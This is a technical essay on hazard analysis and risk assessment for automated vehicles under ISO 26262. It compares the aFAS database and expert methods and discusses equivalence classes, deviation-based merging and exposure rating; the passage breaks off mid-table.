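Bagschik and colleagues presented the database method at a conference in June 2016. ISO 26262 requires a systematic search for hazards and lists several techniques for it, but most were unsuitable here. Brainstorming and checklists seemed unlikely to cover all the relevant situations. Nobody had operated a vehicle of this kind before, so there were no field studies or quality records. A failure mode and effects analysis, which traces the consequences of each failing part, needs a detailed design that does not exist at this stage. The researchers therefore adapted HAZOP, the guide-word method.

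Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed HAZOP in the early 1970s. In the chemical industry, engineers apply its guide words to a component and one of its parameters, such as a valve and its flow. The general HAZOP standard has no guide words for perceiving a lane or planning a path, so Bagschik and colleagues wrote their own. They also needed something to apply the guide words to in place of a component.

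Bagschik and colleagues chose skills, which are activities that the vehicle has to perform, described without any technical solution. Their skill graph has the vehicle's overall task at the top, and arrows lead from each skill to the skills it depends on. The skills just below the top are following the leading vehicle, at a long or short distance, and switching operating modes. Farther down, "select relevant object" depends on perceiving objects and on perceiving the lane boundaries, because the vehicle must detect where the shoulder ends to determine whether an object is in its way. The sensors and actuators are at the bottom.

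The team applied guide words to three kinds of skill.

| Kind of skill | Example | Guide words |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Perceive lane boundaries | No, nonexistent, erroneous, too large, too small |
| Planning | Plan trajectory | Not relevant, relevant but not considered, conflicting, physically not possible |
| Action | Decelerate | Absent, wrong, unattended (probably meaning unintended), too large, too small |

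A malfunction consists of a skill, a parameter and a guide word. For example, "plan trajectory", "turn rate" and "physically not possible" describe a planned path that bends more sharply than the vehicle can steer.

The result was 37 malfunctions of 16 functions. Applying four or five guide words to each function should give at least 64, even if every function had only one parameter. The 37 are therefore presumably a selection, but Bagschik and colleagues publish neither the list nor their reasons for dropping the rest. Any malfunction dropped at this step is missing from the database, because the software combines only those that remain.

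### Scenes with very little detail

The scenes are much coarser than those of the motorway ontology that some of the same researchers built later. Most features have only two or three values.

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Road edge, left and right | Solid marking, dashed marking, guardrail, turf |
| Width of the shoulder | Valid, invalid |
| Curvature | Valid, invalid |
| Weather | Valid, invalid |
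| Traffic in the next lane | Moving, with no speed limit |
| Object on the shoulder | None, solid object such as a car, vulnerable object |
| Protective vehicle | Stopped, at 10 km/h, at 80 km/h |

"Invalid" values are outside the limits in the item definition, such as a bend too tight for the automation. Bagschik and colleagues included these values to find cases in which the vehicle causes harm without any malfunction because it is operating where it should not be. Many of these cases would now count as SOTIF.

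The scenes were kept coarse for two reasons. Experts would need only a qualitative description to predict the vehicle's behavior in each scene, and too much detail would lower the exposure class and possibly the ASIL.

### 21,312 combinations

The software combined every malfunction with every scene. This produced 5,328 combinations in each operating mode and 21,312 in all four.

These figures do not match the 145 scenes that Bagschik and colleagues report in the same paper. Combining 37 malfunctions with 145 scenes would give 5,365 combinations, not 5,328. The correct number of scenes is probably 144, since 37 × 144 = 5,328.

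Those 144 scenes are also hard to reconstruct from the published features. The values for width, curvature, weather, objects and driving state give 72 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3), so a total of 144 would allow only two arrangements of the road edges. Bagschik and colleagues classify 108 scenes as relevant because at most one feature in them is invalid. If three features can each be valid or invalid, only half of the 144 scenes, or 72, should pass this test. With two such features, three quarters would pass, which gives 108. This does not undermine the method, but readers cannot tell exactly which scenes the team analyzed.

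Filters then removed about 93% of the combinations. One filter deleted malfunctions of functions that are not active in a given mode. It removed 2,592 combinations from Manual Mode, where the human driver perceives and plans. Another allowed only one failure at a time, following the team's reading of ISO 26262. An invalid feature, such as bad weather, counted as a failure, so the software deleted any combination of one with a malfunction. Bagschik and colleagues note that the number of relevant events would rise significantly if analysts considered two or more malfunctions together.

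The software also deleted combinations that make no sense, such as overlooking an object on an empty shoulder. Finally, it removed all scenes at 80 km/h from the three automated modes, because the automation drives no faster than 10 km/h. This removed 2,664 combinations from each of these modes.

A team of experts went through what was left and judged whether each combination was hazardous.

| Mode | Combinations | Left after filtering | Judged hazardous | Hazardous share of those left |
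|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Mode | 5,328 | 373 | 238 | 64% |
| Safe Halt | 5,328 | 344 | 105 | 31% |
| Follow Mode | 5,328 | 377 | 170 | 45% |
| Coupled Mode | 5,328 | 368 | 237 | 64% |
| Total | 21,312 | 1,462 | 750 | 51% |

The published reductions for the four filters add up to 19,169 combinations, but 19,850 were removed in total. Bagschik and colleagues call these filters the "major factors", so smaller factors may explain the other 681.

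*Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same institute, describes the 750 as the scenarios that still needed manual assessment after automatic filtering. In the original table, 1,462 combinations remained after filtering, and experts judged 750 of them hazardous. The original table is the better source because it lists both numbers for every mode. The difference affects workload estimates. At five minutes per combination, assessing 1,462 takes about 122 hours, while assessing 750 takes about 63.

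The filters may also delete too much, because each relies on an assumption about the vehicle that a malfunction could break. The speed filter assumes that the vehicle is never in an automated mode at 80 km/h, but the project's expert analysis includes an unwanted change from Manual Mode to Safe Halt in a convoy at up to 90 km/h. This event could have stayed in the database only as a Manual Mode entry, and only if the team counted mode switching as an active function while a person drives. The hazard itself, sudden braking at speed, probably stayed in the database either way, because a fault in the skill "decelerate" has the same effect.

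### The expert analysis

Experts from the industrial partners and the university produced the hazard analysis that Stolte and colleagues published in 2017. The experts had between one and more than ten years of experience, and they worked through a series of meetings without a database. They limited the item to the "AFA Logic", the control logic for automated operation. The brakes, steering, drivetrain and sensors were outside the item but could inherit safety requirements from it.

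Each pass ran through the usual steps, from the item's functions to the safety goals. The aFAS group then returned to the start through one of two loops. It had adapted this process from other researchers, who used a single loop. They started with a rough description of the function, whereas the aFAS group already had a well-developed item definition.

In the loop called item refinement, the group changes what the vehicle is supposed to do, usually by making it do less. This is how the group came to drop the plan to drive around obstacles through the right lane. Graubohm and Maurer (2024) describe two problems with the plan in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a German handbook chapter. Entering moving traffic was dangerous in itself, and the maneuver also ruled out the simplest safeguard for the rest of the journey, a general ban on crossing the edge of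 the shoulder. After dropping this one rare maneuver, the group was able to impose the ban everywhere.

The other loop, safety refinement, keeps the function unchanged and divides hazardous events into more precise ones so that engineers can build what the safety goals require. The separate goal for the steering limit came from this loop.

Graubohm and Maurer report that, besides faults in the electronics, the experts considered whether workers might misread the vehicle's operating mode and whether sensors that were not defective might still fail to recognize a lane marking or the leading vehicle. This covered part of what ISO 21448 now requires.

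The finished table has 59 rows and leads to 17 safety goals. Fourteen of the rows begin with "No Hazard", although Nolte and colleagues refer to 59 hazardous scenarios. Four rows are rated ASIL D, one C, 21 B, two A and 31 QM. Two of the ASIL D rows concern Manual Mode, in which a person drives. The AFA Logic has access to the steering and brakes, so a fault could turn the wheels or lock them at full road speed, even though the automation is supposed to be off.

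Here are three rows for Follow Mode, in shortened form.

| Row | Malfunction | Hazardous event | S | E | C | ASIL | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | The display shows the wrong operating mode | The vehicle unexpectedly follows the leading vehicle into an acceleration or deceleration lane, enters the right lane, and a truck touches it | S2 | E4 | C1 | A | Ensure that the display shows the actual mode |
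| 41 | The vehicle does not follow the hard shoulder | It drifts into the right lane. One truck avoids it, but the next truck sees it too late and touches it | S2 | E4 | C2 | B | Prevent the vehicle from crossing the shoulder markings |
| 43 | The vehicle does not react to an obstacle | It hits a stopped car while a person is standing in between | S2 | E2 | C1 | QM | Ensure that it detects relevant obstacles and stops |

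Row 43 has a close counterpart in the database. Bagschik and colleagues' printed example is a vehicle in Follow Mode at 10 km/h that disregards a vulnerable object (a person or an animal) on the shoulder. Their experts judged it hazardous because the vehicle would injure whoever was there. The corresponding event in the HARA is rated only QM because the experts expected severe but not fatal injuries at that speed, considered the situation rare, and thought a person could easily step aside. "Hazardous" in the database therefore means only that someone could get hurt. The team would still have had to rate the 750 combinations to learn which ones need an ASIL.

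Row 37 surprised the group. Before the project, its experts had underestimated how much work the control logic and the display would take. A display error can be dangerous because a worker who wrongly believes that the vehicle is in Safe Halt may drive off, and the vehicle then follows into a part of the road where Follow Mode does not work.

The experts rated controllability C1 in row 37 but C2 in row 41, although they justified both ratings by saying, in exactly the same words, that the vehicle drifts slowly and following traffic is normally able to react. With C2, row 37 and the safety goal for the display would have ASIL B instead of A. The group may have had a good reason for the difference, such as the vehicle's delayed start, but the table does not include one. Readers can notice this only because the team wrote down a reason for every rating, which the published results of the database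 method do not include.

After the analysis, the team wrote a safety concept. *Functional Safety Concept Generation within the Process of Preliminary Design* (2019) lists its requirements in full. The industrial partners turned the concept into technical requirements and built the system. According to Graubohm and Maurer, the team tested the vehicle on a closed track, then on a new motorway that had not yet opened, and finally in live traffic, and injected faults to see whether the safety mechanisms worked. At the public demonstration in 2018, nobody was in the protective vehicle. A person in the leading vehicle could stop it by radio but could not steer it.

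### What each analysis could miss

Bagschik and colleagues admit that they cannot prove their list is complete and that, as far as they know, no measure of completeness exists. They planned to compare the list next with the hazards that experts had found. The later papers by Stolte and colleagues and by Graubohm and colleagues compare the two methods in general terms but do not match the hazards one by one.

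The published features and rows allow a partial check. In row 16 of the expert table, the vehicle stands on a slope in Safe Halt and starts to roll toward the right lane, which gives ASIL B. The database has no feature for slopes. It also has only one value for traffic, so it cannot represent a truck that hides the protective vehicle from the truck behind, a situation the experts used repeatedly. The database could still have produced the underlying hazards, since "accelerate" can malfunction on a flat road too. But an expert who read "moving traffic" might not have thought of the hidden vehicle and might have judged the event easier to control.

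The database systematically varies the weather and the curvature, but no row of the expert table mentions either. The experts handled such conditions more generally, through rows in which the vehicle leaves its functional limits and fails to stop. This may well be enough, but it depends on someone having listed the limits correctly.

The experts' own history better shows how easily a group can overlook something. They identified unwanted braking with a working anti-lock system and rated it ASIL C. They added the safety goal for unwanted braking without one only in a later round. In that event, the wheels lock and the vehicle can no longer steer, so it is rated ASIL D. If they had stopped a round earlier, they would have missed one of the project's most demanding safety goals, even though it was closely related to one they already had.

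The database might not have done better on this point. Its skill graph has a "decelerate" skill but none for keeping the wheels from locking, so "too much deceleration" might have covered both cases in one entry. A third safety analysis of the vehicle, which members of the group published in 2017, started from systems theory instead.

Stolte and colleagues discuss a rule by the safety researcher Rolf Johansson for deciding when a group of experts can stop looking for scenarios. The experts challenge each scenario in turn, and if the additional scenarios they find lead to no new safety goals, the list is probably complete. The aFAS group also checked whether a further scenario would raise the ASIL of an existing goal, since a complete list of goals is of little use if some of the ratings are too low. The rule is sensible, but it depends on what these particular experts can think of, and Stolte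 and colleagues warn that relying on expert knowledge alone could lead to missed scenarios and unsafe systems.

### Tracing a hazard to its cause

Each database entry includes the skill that failed, so engineers can trace a hazard to a function without further work. Graubohm and colleagues consider this an advantage of starting with malfunctions. If engineers start with the vehicle's visible behavior, they have to establish these links afterward.

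Engineers can also use the skill graph to derive requirements for individual skills from a safety goal. Nolte and colleagues start with the goal of keeping a safe distance from the shoulder's left marking. For the skill "follow hard shoulder", this goal requires the vehicle to stay at least 0.28 meters from the marking. For "control lateral dynamics", a skill lower in the graph, the controller may overshoot its target by at most 0.28 meters. Engineers can test whether the controller stays within this limit, and the vehicle can monitor it while driving.

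The expert analysis began with an item definition written in ordinary language, with some tables and figures. The group needed several rounds to pick out the functions by hand because the definition omitted some and was inconsistent about others. Stolte and colleagues recommend more formal notation for larger systems. The table's history is still visible because they left the numbers of discarded rows unused and marked later additions with letters. The rows run up to 52, with nine numbers missing.

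The experts did not list the operational scenarios in writing before looking for hazards. Graubohm and colleagues later found that the table was based on 14 distinct scenarios. A reader can see why a row is there, but cannot tell whether the experts considered a missing scenario harmless or never thought of it. With the database, a reader can in principle find this out from the feature list and the filters.

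### The cost of duplicates

Neither team reports how many hours it spent. The database method required 1,462 judgments just to separate the hazardous combinations from the harmless ones. The expert table has 59 rows, which give severity, exposure, controllability and a safety goal where one applies, but it took repeated meetings with specialists from several companies. For this one vehicle, the expert method probably took less work. Graubohm and colleagues think it succeeded because the vehicle's operational design domain was so limited. They think more complex automated vehicles will need a systematic combination of scenarios and malfunctions.

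Much of the database's extra work was repetition. Bagschik and colleagues acknowledge that several events led to the same hazard and the same ASIL. For example, shoulder width does not affect how the vehicle accelerates, but the software still created separate entries for a valid and an invalid width. Different malfunctions can also cause the same vehicle motion. If the vehicle drifts into the right lane, other drivers face the same danger whether the camera misread the marking, the planning software chose a bad path or the steering failed. For this reason, Graubohm and colleagues later replaced the 37 malfunctions with six deviations in the vehicle's motion.

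Bagschik and colleagues suggested merging such entries into equivalence classes, so that experts would assess each class only once. They noted that this is difficult because whoever forms the classes has to prove that no hazardous event is lost.

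## Which scenes can be assessed together?

The aFAS database contained many scenes that led to the same hazard and the same rating, and larger generated catalogs probably contain many more. Assessing such scenes together saves time, but a team that groups the wrong scenes can miss the one in which a malfunction kills someone.

A merger is safe if the group's rating is at least as high as that of its worst member, and if every hazard in any member still appears in the group's entry. For a group of scenes G and a malfunction m, this means

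ASIL(G, m) ≥ ASIL(s, m) and H(G, m) ⊇ H(s, m) for every scene s in G,

where H lists the hazards, including who could be hurt.

A merged entry can have a high enough rating for every scene it covers and still leave out a hazard. Suppose an automated shuttle bus brakes for no reason. In one scene, a car following closely hits the bus, which gives ASIL C. In another, the road behind is empty but a standing passenger falls, which gives ASIL A. A merged entry at ASIL C is rated high enough for both scenes, but if it lists only the collision, the team may write a safety goal such as "prevent full braking while another vehicle is close behind", which would not protect the passenger when the road behind is empty.

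A team could always satisfy the condition on ratings by giving everything ASIL D, so a useful merger also has to avoid rating harmless scenes too high. Johansson, whose stopping rule came up in the aFAS project, calls the choice of hazardous events a paradox, because events that are too general make the analysis too conservative and events that are too specific make the list almost infinite. Johansson proposes rules that cut the list to a limited number of events that still lead to every safety goal. *The Importance of Active Choices in Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Johansson's 2015 position paper, explains that very general events make it easier to show that a list is complete but can put a high ASIL on too much of the vehicle. The paper recommends stating in each hazard exactly how the system fails.

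### Scene features that make no difference

An equivalence class is a group of scenes that all lead to the same result, so any one of them can represent the rest. Bagschik and colleagues suggested forming these classes one feature at a time. For each category of skill, the team would look for parts of the scene that don't affect how the skill performs. For the skill "accelerate", for example, dropping shoulder width would halve the number of scenes.

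In a HARA, analysts assume that the skill has already failed, so this test is not quite the right one. The feature matters if it changes the harm. Shoulder width may change it even for acceleration. The aFAS experts rated a collision with a person on the shoulder only QM, partly because the person could step aside. On a narrow shoulder between a guardrail and moving traffic, the person may have nowhere to step. If that raised controllability to C3, the event would need ASIL A.

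Bagschik and colleagues are therefore right to worry about proving that no hazardous event is lost. The obvious proof is to rate every scene in the class, but the class was supposed to save that work. Checking a sample helps only a little. If a tenth of the scenes in a class deserve a higher rating, a random sample of 30 will miss all of them about 4% of the time. A sample of that size will almost always miss a single dangerous scene among thousands.

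Physics can provide a better reason to assess scenes together when their outcome depends on a few measurable quantities. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment beyond ISO 26262* (Lurie and Miller, 2018) breaks the analysis of an automated driving function into smaller tasks and combines equivalence classes with impact analyses. The resulting HARA is manageable and identifies the parameters relevant to safety and their safe boundaries. With such boundaries, analysts can rate a range of values at once.

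The hypothetical emergency brake shows how this could work. With the earlier assumptions (130 km/h, a 1.5-second reaction time and both cars braking at 9 m/s²), the speed difference at impact depends on the gap between the cars as follows.

| Gap | Speed difference at impact |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 34 km/h |
| 10 to 44 m | 49 km/h |
| 50 m | 31 km/h |
| More than 54 m | No collision |

The impact speed is the same for gaps from about 10 to 44 meters because the front car loses 49 km/h while the second driver is reacting, and after that both cars slow down at the same rate. These gaps therefore form one equivalence class for impact speed. The smallest safe gap is the distance the second car travels in 1.5 seconds, which is 54 meters at 130 km/h and 21 meters at 50 km/h.

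These classes depend on the assumptions. If the second car can brake at only 6 m/s², the speed difference keeps growing after its driver reacts. The range from 10 to 44 meters then no longer forms one class, and the safe boundary is farther away. If analysts publish the formula along with the classes, others can check how the assumptions affect them.

### Malfunctions that look the same from outside

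The number of pairs also falls if a team merges malfunctions. Graubohm and colleagues do this by ignoring what goes wrong inside the vehicle and looking only at how it moves. Each of their scenarios includes a description of the desired behavior, and analysts then introduce deviations from it. There are six main ones:

- The vehicle fails to accelerate, brake or change course when it should (three deviations).
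- The vehicle accelerates, brakes or changes course when it should not, or does so in the wrong way (three deviations).

Graubohm and colleagues express the argument with sets. Let M be the set of malfunctions, D the set of deviations, and S the set of scenes (not severity here). A function g assigns each malfunction to the deviation it causes, and a function f assigns each pair to its hazards. The conventional method examines the pairs in M × S, and the new one examines those in D × S. For complex automated vehicles, they find that

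|D × S| < |M × S|, while f(M × S) ⊆ f(D × S).

There are fewer pairs to examine, and no hazard is lost. The set D may also contain deviations that no single malfunction causes. Graubohm and colleagues keep these because they also want to find unsafe behavior that has other causes.

Each of the 37 malfunctions in the aFAS database fits one of the six deviations. Assessing the deviations instead of the malfunctions in each of the database's 108 relevant scenes would reduce the number of pairs from 3,996 to 648, if operating modes are not distinguished. At five minutes per pair, the assessment would take 54 hours instead of 333. Filters can reduce the number of pairs further. For example, a failure to brake matters only in the part of a scenario where the vehicle needs to brake.

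Graubohm and colleagues use one entry for a car that drifts into the oncoming lane of a two-lane road, whatever the cause. They list nine kinds of cause, from inaccurate lane detection to a defective wheel, and say there are more.

The claim that no hazard disappears holds only for harm caused by the vehicle's motion. Headlights that fail on a dark road can endanger people even if the car keeps moving as intended. The aFAS experts relied on the protective vehicle's warning board when they judged that other drivers could cope with a vehicle sticking out into the right lane. The six deviations do not include an unlit warning board, so a team would have to add entries for lights, signals, doors and anything else whose failure can hurt people without changing the vehicle's motion.

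The six deviations also aren't divided by size. Faulty steering counts as an improper change of course whether it stays within the aFAS vehicle's steering limit or exceeds it. A single entry for both cases would have to carry ASIL D, and the team would lose the benefit of its separate goal for the limit. Graubohm and colleagues recognize that braking too little and not braking at all can be different hazardous events. Splitting each deviation into a small and a large version would give 1,296 pairs for the 108 scenes, still only about a third of the original number.

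### The occluded pedestrian

Graubohm and colleagues developed the method for UNICARagil, a project in which eight German universities planned four driverless vehicles for city traffic. The vehicles share a platform whose wheels can each turn by up to 90 degrees, so a vehicle can suddenly move sideways without first turning its body.

In one of the project's scenarios, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction into the opposite lane of a two-lane city road and walks toward the center line. The automated vehicle slows because it cannot reliably predict what the pedestrian will do. The pedestrian stops at the center line to let it pass. The vehicle moves as far away as its lane allows and passes at low speed.

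The team introduced five deviations and had experts assess the consequences.

| Deviation | Hazardous consequence |
|---|---|
| The vehicle does not slow down | It hits the pedestrian |
| The vehicle does not move to the side of its lane | None listed |
| The vehicle accelerates | It hits the pedestrian |
| The vehicle brakes rapidly | The passengers are at risk |
| The vehicle changes course | It hits the pedestrian, or something at the roadside |

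The whole scenario takes five entries, however many sensors and programs could cause the deviations. The list also shows why analysts should record their reasons for leaving a deviation out. The vehicle was supposed to slow down and move aside because the pedestrian might start walking again. The experts listed a hazard for not slowing down but none for staying in the middle of the lane. They may have decided that low speed was enough protection, but the published analysis includes no explanation.

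Rapid braking appears only as a danger to passengers because no car follows the vehicle in this scenario. Merging the malfunctions does not make up for leaving out a scene with a following car.

Even with only six deviations, the motorway catalog would produce almost four million pairs if it had about 660,000 scenes, as in the rough estimate for the ontology. Graubohm and colleagues recommend starting with a few important scenarios to obtain a first set of safety goals, then analyzing an exhaustive set later in development. Engineers also still do some of the work on malfunctions when they link the hazards back to functions for the safety concept, but they do it once for each hazard that matters instead of for every pair.

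### Keeping only what affects the consequences

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The analysis also pairs scenarios with visible behavior, regardless of cause. For example, false braking may come from a software bug, a flipped bit in the hardware or an object that the perception system misclassified. Werling and colleagues argue that no kind of cause can be ruled out in advance for most hazardous behavior of a Level 3 vehicle, so separating faults from the limits of sensors would only duplicate the analysis.

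The framework then reduces each scenario to the parameters that affect the consequences of a behavior, leaving out those that could only provoke it. Rain, for example, can make a vehicle more likely to brake too little. But once the analyst assumes that it has done so, the collision is the same in rain and sunshine. According to Werling and colleagues, this reduction makes the analysis tractable.

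Their risk formula shows why it works. For short-lived scenarios, the rate of injuries is

λ_injury = λ_s × p_b × p_c × p_i,

where λ_s is how often the scenario occurs, p_b is the probability of the hazardous behavior in it, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision injures someone. Exposure corresponds to λ_s, controllability to p_c and severity to p_i. A parameter that changes only p_b has no influence on any of the three ratings.

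In one of their examples, with simplified numbers, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car in front steers around it, but the automated vehicle does not react. The analysts choose limits for the speed and for how far the obstacle sticks out so that the automated vehicle always hits the obstacle unless it reacts, which makes p_c equal to 1 for every scene in the group. Fleet data show one such scenario every 50 hours, and the analysts estimate a 10% chance of a fatal injury. They rate the group S3, E2 and C3, which gives ASIL B. This rating covers many speeds and positions without underrating the collision risk in any of them.

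The same reasoning is riskier for other behaviors. Werling and colleagues' rain example concerns a vehicle that brakes too little. When a vehicle brakes for no reason, rain also affects the traffic behind it. In the aFAS example of moderate braking in a convoy, the vehicle behind needed about 90 of the 113 meters it had. If a wet road limits its deceleration to 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², it needs 116 meters, which is more than it had. Analysts therefore have to decide for each behavior which parameters they can leave out.

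A parameter that affects both the cause and the consequences can distort a rating even if the analyst averages carefully. Suppose it rains for 10% of driving time, false braking is ten times as frequent in rain, and 5% of following drivers crash on a dry road but 30% on a wet one. Averaged over all driving time, 7.5% crash, which corresponds to C2. But more than half of the false braking happens in rain, so about 18% of the drivers who face it crash, which corresponds to C3. Werling and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend either cautious estimates or splitting the scenario.

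Engineers return to the omitted parameters during validation, when they measure how weather and other conditions affect the sensors and then simulate the scenarios. The first analysis can be short because this later one covers the causes. A team that adopted the shorter list without the later work would not have assessed how rain affects its sensors. Werling and colleagues build the list by combining the six-layer model with a model of the desired driving behavior, then check it against field data. They do not claim that the list is complete, and say that they know of no method that can guarantee finding every hazard.

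### Coarse grids

Dividing the operating conditions into a few broad categories takes much less effort. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) does this for delivery vans that drive themselves between washing bays, chargers and loading docks. Sensors in the depot monitor the whole floor, and a central computer sends each van its path.

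The grid has four boxes, which combine two speed bands (below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph) with two access conditions (whether or not people may walk freely where the vans drive). The analysis combines these boxes with eight hazards, such as a loss of braking, a delayed message from the infrastructure and an unavailable emergency stop, giving 32 possible entries. All eight hazards lead to a collision with a pedestrian. Pandey and colleagues publish ratings for only three of the four boxes and group the ratings by safety goal.

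| Safety goal, shortened | Low speed, restricted access | High speed, restricted access | High speed, free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect obstacles from the van | QM | QM | B |
| Brake to a full stop | QM | QM | B |
| Limit speed and acceleration | A | A | C |
| Monitor the radio link | QM | QM | A |
| Detect obstacles from the infrastructure | QM | A | C |
| Keep the emergency stop available | QM | A | C |

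The box for low speed with free access is missing. Its ratings presumably lie between those for low speed with restricted access and those for high speed with free access, but for infrastructure-based obstacle detection that range runs from QM to ASIL C. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with low speed and restricted access, so they may not have needed the fourth box yet. However, a worker who walks into a restricted area creates the situation this box would cover, and a HARA should include this kind of foreseeable misuse.

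The upper speed band also extends to 25 mph, although the vans are supposed to drive at no more than 15 mph. Pandey and colleagues justify the band's severity rating of S3 with the injuries expected at 25 mph. Using that speed is reasonable for unintended acceleration, which could push a van beyond its limit. When the system fails to detect a pedestrian and the van is driving normally, the relevant maximum is 15 mph, at which the van has only 36% of the kinetic energy it would have at 25 mph. If the severity at that speed were S2, the safety goal for infrastructure sensing would drop from ASIL C to ASIL B.

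A coarse grid can still be informative if its boundaries are well chosen. Below 10 mph, the vans can stop within 10 meters, the assumed range of their own sensors. The 10 mph boundary therefore separates vans that can stop within the distance they can see from vans that may not. A boundary loses this advantage if the calculation behind it is wrong. Pandey and colleagues let a van continue for three seconds after it loses contact with the infrastructure, because they calculate that it travels 10 meters in that time at 15 mph. It actually travels about 20 meters, twice the range of its sensors.

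The ratings for the vans' own obstacle detection and brakes look too low for a different reason. Pandey and colleagues rate both ASIL B rather than C at high speed with free access because automatic emergency braking makes the situation easier to control. But emergency braking needs both obstacle detection and brakes, so it cannot help when either has failed. It is also part of the system under analysis, so the usual rule against crediting safety mechanisms applies.

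Finally, the grid uses broad categories for scenes but not for malfunctions. Graubohm and colleagues' method would merge several of the eight hazards, since a van that fails to brake for a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether its sensors or its brakes are at fault. The list of hazards omits collisions with the human-driven vehicles that also use the depot, and analysts could use the time saved to assess those collisions.

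### Merging the ratings

Each group needs a rating, but combining the worst severity, the worst exposure and the worst controllability among its members can give a misleading one. Two rows of Stolte and colleagues' table illustrate this. In both, the empty protective vehicle is standing on a sloping hard shoulder when it switches to Manual Mode by mistake, starts to roll and drifts into the right lane.

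| Row | Traffic in the right lane | S | E | C | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Trucks. The first avoids the vehicle, but hides it from the second, which touches it slightly | S2 | E4 | C2 | B |
| 10a | Cars. One hits the vehicle although it is clearly visible | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Worst of each rating | – | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |

The combined row has ASIL C, although neither scene needs more than ASIL B. It takes the severity of the car crash and the controllability of the hidden vehicle. This can never produce too low a result, apart from the added exposure of several scenes together, but it often produces one that is too high. The reason is that

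max(S + E + C) ≤ max S + max E + max C.

In an extreme case, three scenes rated S3/E1/C1, S1/E4/C1 and S1/E1/C3 are each QM on their own. Assessing them together with the worst value of each rating (S3/E4/C3) gives ASIL D.

The aFAS table has ten pairs of rows with the same two sets of ratings as rows 10 and 10a. Combining the worst ratings in each pair would raise six of the project's 17 safety goals from ASIL B to C, including the goal of staying behind the shoulder markings. The control logic would then need stricter development, though no scene in the table justifies it.

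The combination may still be worth checking, because it could describe a real scene that nobody listed, and here it probably does. A car following closely behind a truck might not see the protective vehicle and could hit it hard. The table includes trucks behind trucks and cars with a clear view, but no car behind a truck. Experts might rate that scene S3, E4 and C2, and ASIL C would then be correct after all.

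Rows 19 and 19a cover a similar case, in which the protective vehicle fails to stop for a broken-down car. A person standing between the two vehicles could be badly hurt but can step aside (S2, E2, C1). People sitting in the car cannot react but are protected (S0, E2, C3). Both rows are QM, but combining the highest S, E and C ratings from the two rows gives ASIL A. Someone kneeling beside the car to change a wheel might be both unprotected and slow to react.

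So a team should merge the finished ratings of real scenes and should not assemble a rating from the worst parameters of different ones. If it has rated every member, it can give the shared safety goal the highest ASIL among them. To save more work, it can rate the group as a whole, provided that severity and controllability come from the same scene:

class sum of the group = E_group + max(S + C),

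where E_group covers the exposure to all the scenes together. For rows 10 and 10a this gives 4 + 4 = 8, or ASIL B. An analyst needs only the scenes that could be the worst. If one scene is at least as severe and at least as hard to control as another, the milder one needs no separate rating, but its exposure still counts. Neither row 10 nor row 10a is worse than the other in both respects, so both have to stay.

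This rule can still rate a group too high if it combines a rare, deadly scene with a common, mild one, because the deadly scene then gets the exposure of both. Kugler Maag's rule of thumb avoids most such cases by combining hazardous events only when all three of their ratings agree. Rows 10 and 10a both have ASIL B, but they stay separate under this rule because their three ratings don't all agree. Keeping them apart also preserves the reasons for the ratings, which engineers need when the vehicle changes. For example, a more visible warning board might help a driver with a clear view, but it would do little for one stuck behind a truck.

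## How is exposure rated for a scenario?

A scenario's exposure depends on how much traffic it covers. Dividing it into smaller scenarios therefore gives each one a lower exposure than the original, even though the vehicle and the roads have not changed. A scenario's severity and controllability stay the same however many other scenarios the catalog contains.

### The splitting problem

Suppose an automated car can steer sharply for no reason. On a country road with oncoming traffic, this could easily kill someone (S3), and hardly anyone could prevent the crash (C3). The car spends 12% of its driving time in this scenario, so exposure is E4 and the event is rated ASIL D.

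Now suppose software generates the catalog with five kinds of weather and three kinds of light, so the single scenario becomes 15 scenes. If the scenes are equally common, each takes up 0.8% of driving time, which is rated E2. Each of the 15 events then needs only ASIL B, and the safety goal drops from D to B. The developers could build the steering to a lower standard only because the description now includes weather and light.

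In a large catalog, almost every scene gets a low exposure rating if scenes are rated one by one. Scenes that do not overlap can together fill at most 100% of driving time, so at most nine can exceed 10% each, and at most 100 can reach 1%. If a team rated each of the 1,016 generated motorway scenes by its share of driving time, at least 916 would get E2 or lower, whatever the traffic was like. None of those could need more than ASIL B, even with the worst severity and controllability.

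ISO 26262 forbids a level of detail in the list of situations that would "lead to an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL". *SAHARA*, a doctoral thesis on structured hazard analysis (Kemmann, 2015), quotes this requirement from the standard's first edition.

Some lowering of exposure is therefore appropriate. Kemmann's test is that a situation should include all the conditions the hazard needs to lead to an accident, and no others. In the steering example, the description should include oncoming traffic, because the head-on crash cannot happen without it, but not the weather, since the crash can happen in sunshine too. To apply the test, analysts also have to know what each word in a description means. Kemmann's example is "ice", which might mean that it is cold or that the road is slippery, and only a slippery road would affect braking distance.

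Bagschik and colleagues kept their aFAS scenes coarse partly to avoid this problem, but coarse features alone don't prevent it. If the roughly 144 scenes in their database had equal shares of operating time, each would take up about 0.7%, which is still E2.

### Adding the scenes back together

Testers need the detail, so a team should keep the scenes separate in the catalog and combine them only to rate exposure. The standard's definition supports this. As *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* quotes it, exposure means being in a situation that "can be hazardous if coincident with the failure mode under analysis". Exposure thus refers to a particular failure, and every scene in which that failure does comparable harm should count toward it. For a hazard h, the combined share of driving time is

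p(h) = Σ p(s), over all non-overlapping scenes s in which h does comparable harm.

The team then looks up the exposure class for the sum. In the steering example, the sum is 15 × 0.8% = 12%, so exposure is E4 again and the safety goal returns to ASIL D. Dividing the weather into 50 kinds instead of five would not change the result.

It is harder to decide which harm is comparable. Here is an invented example for a car that brakes for no reason.

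| Scenes | Share of driving time | S and C | E on its own | ASIL on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
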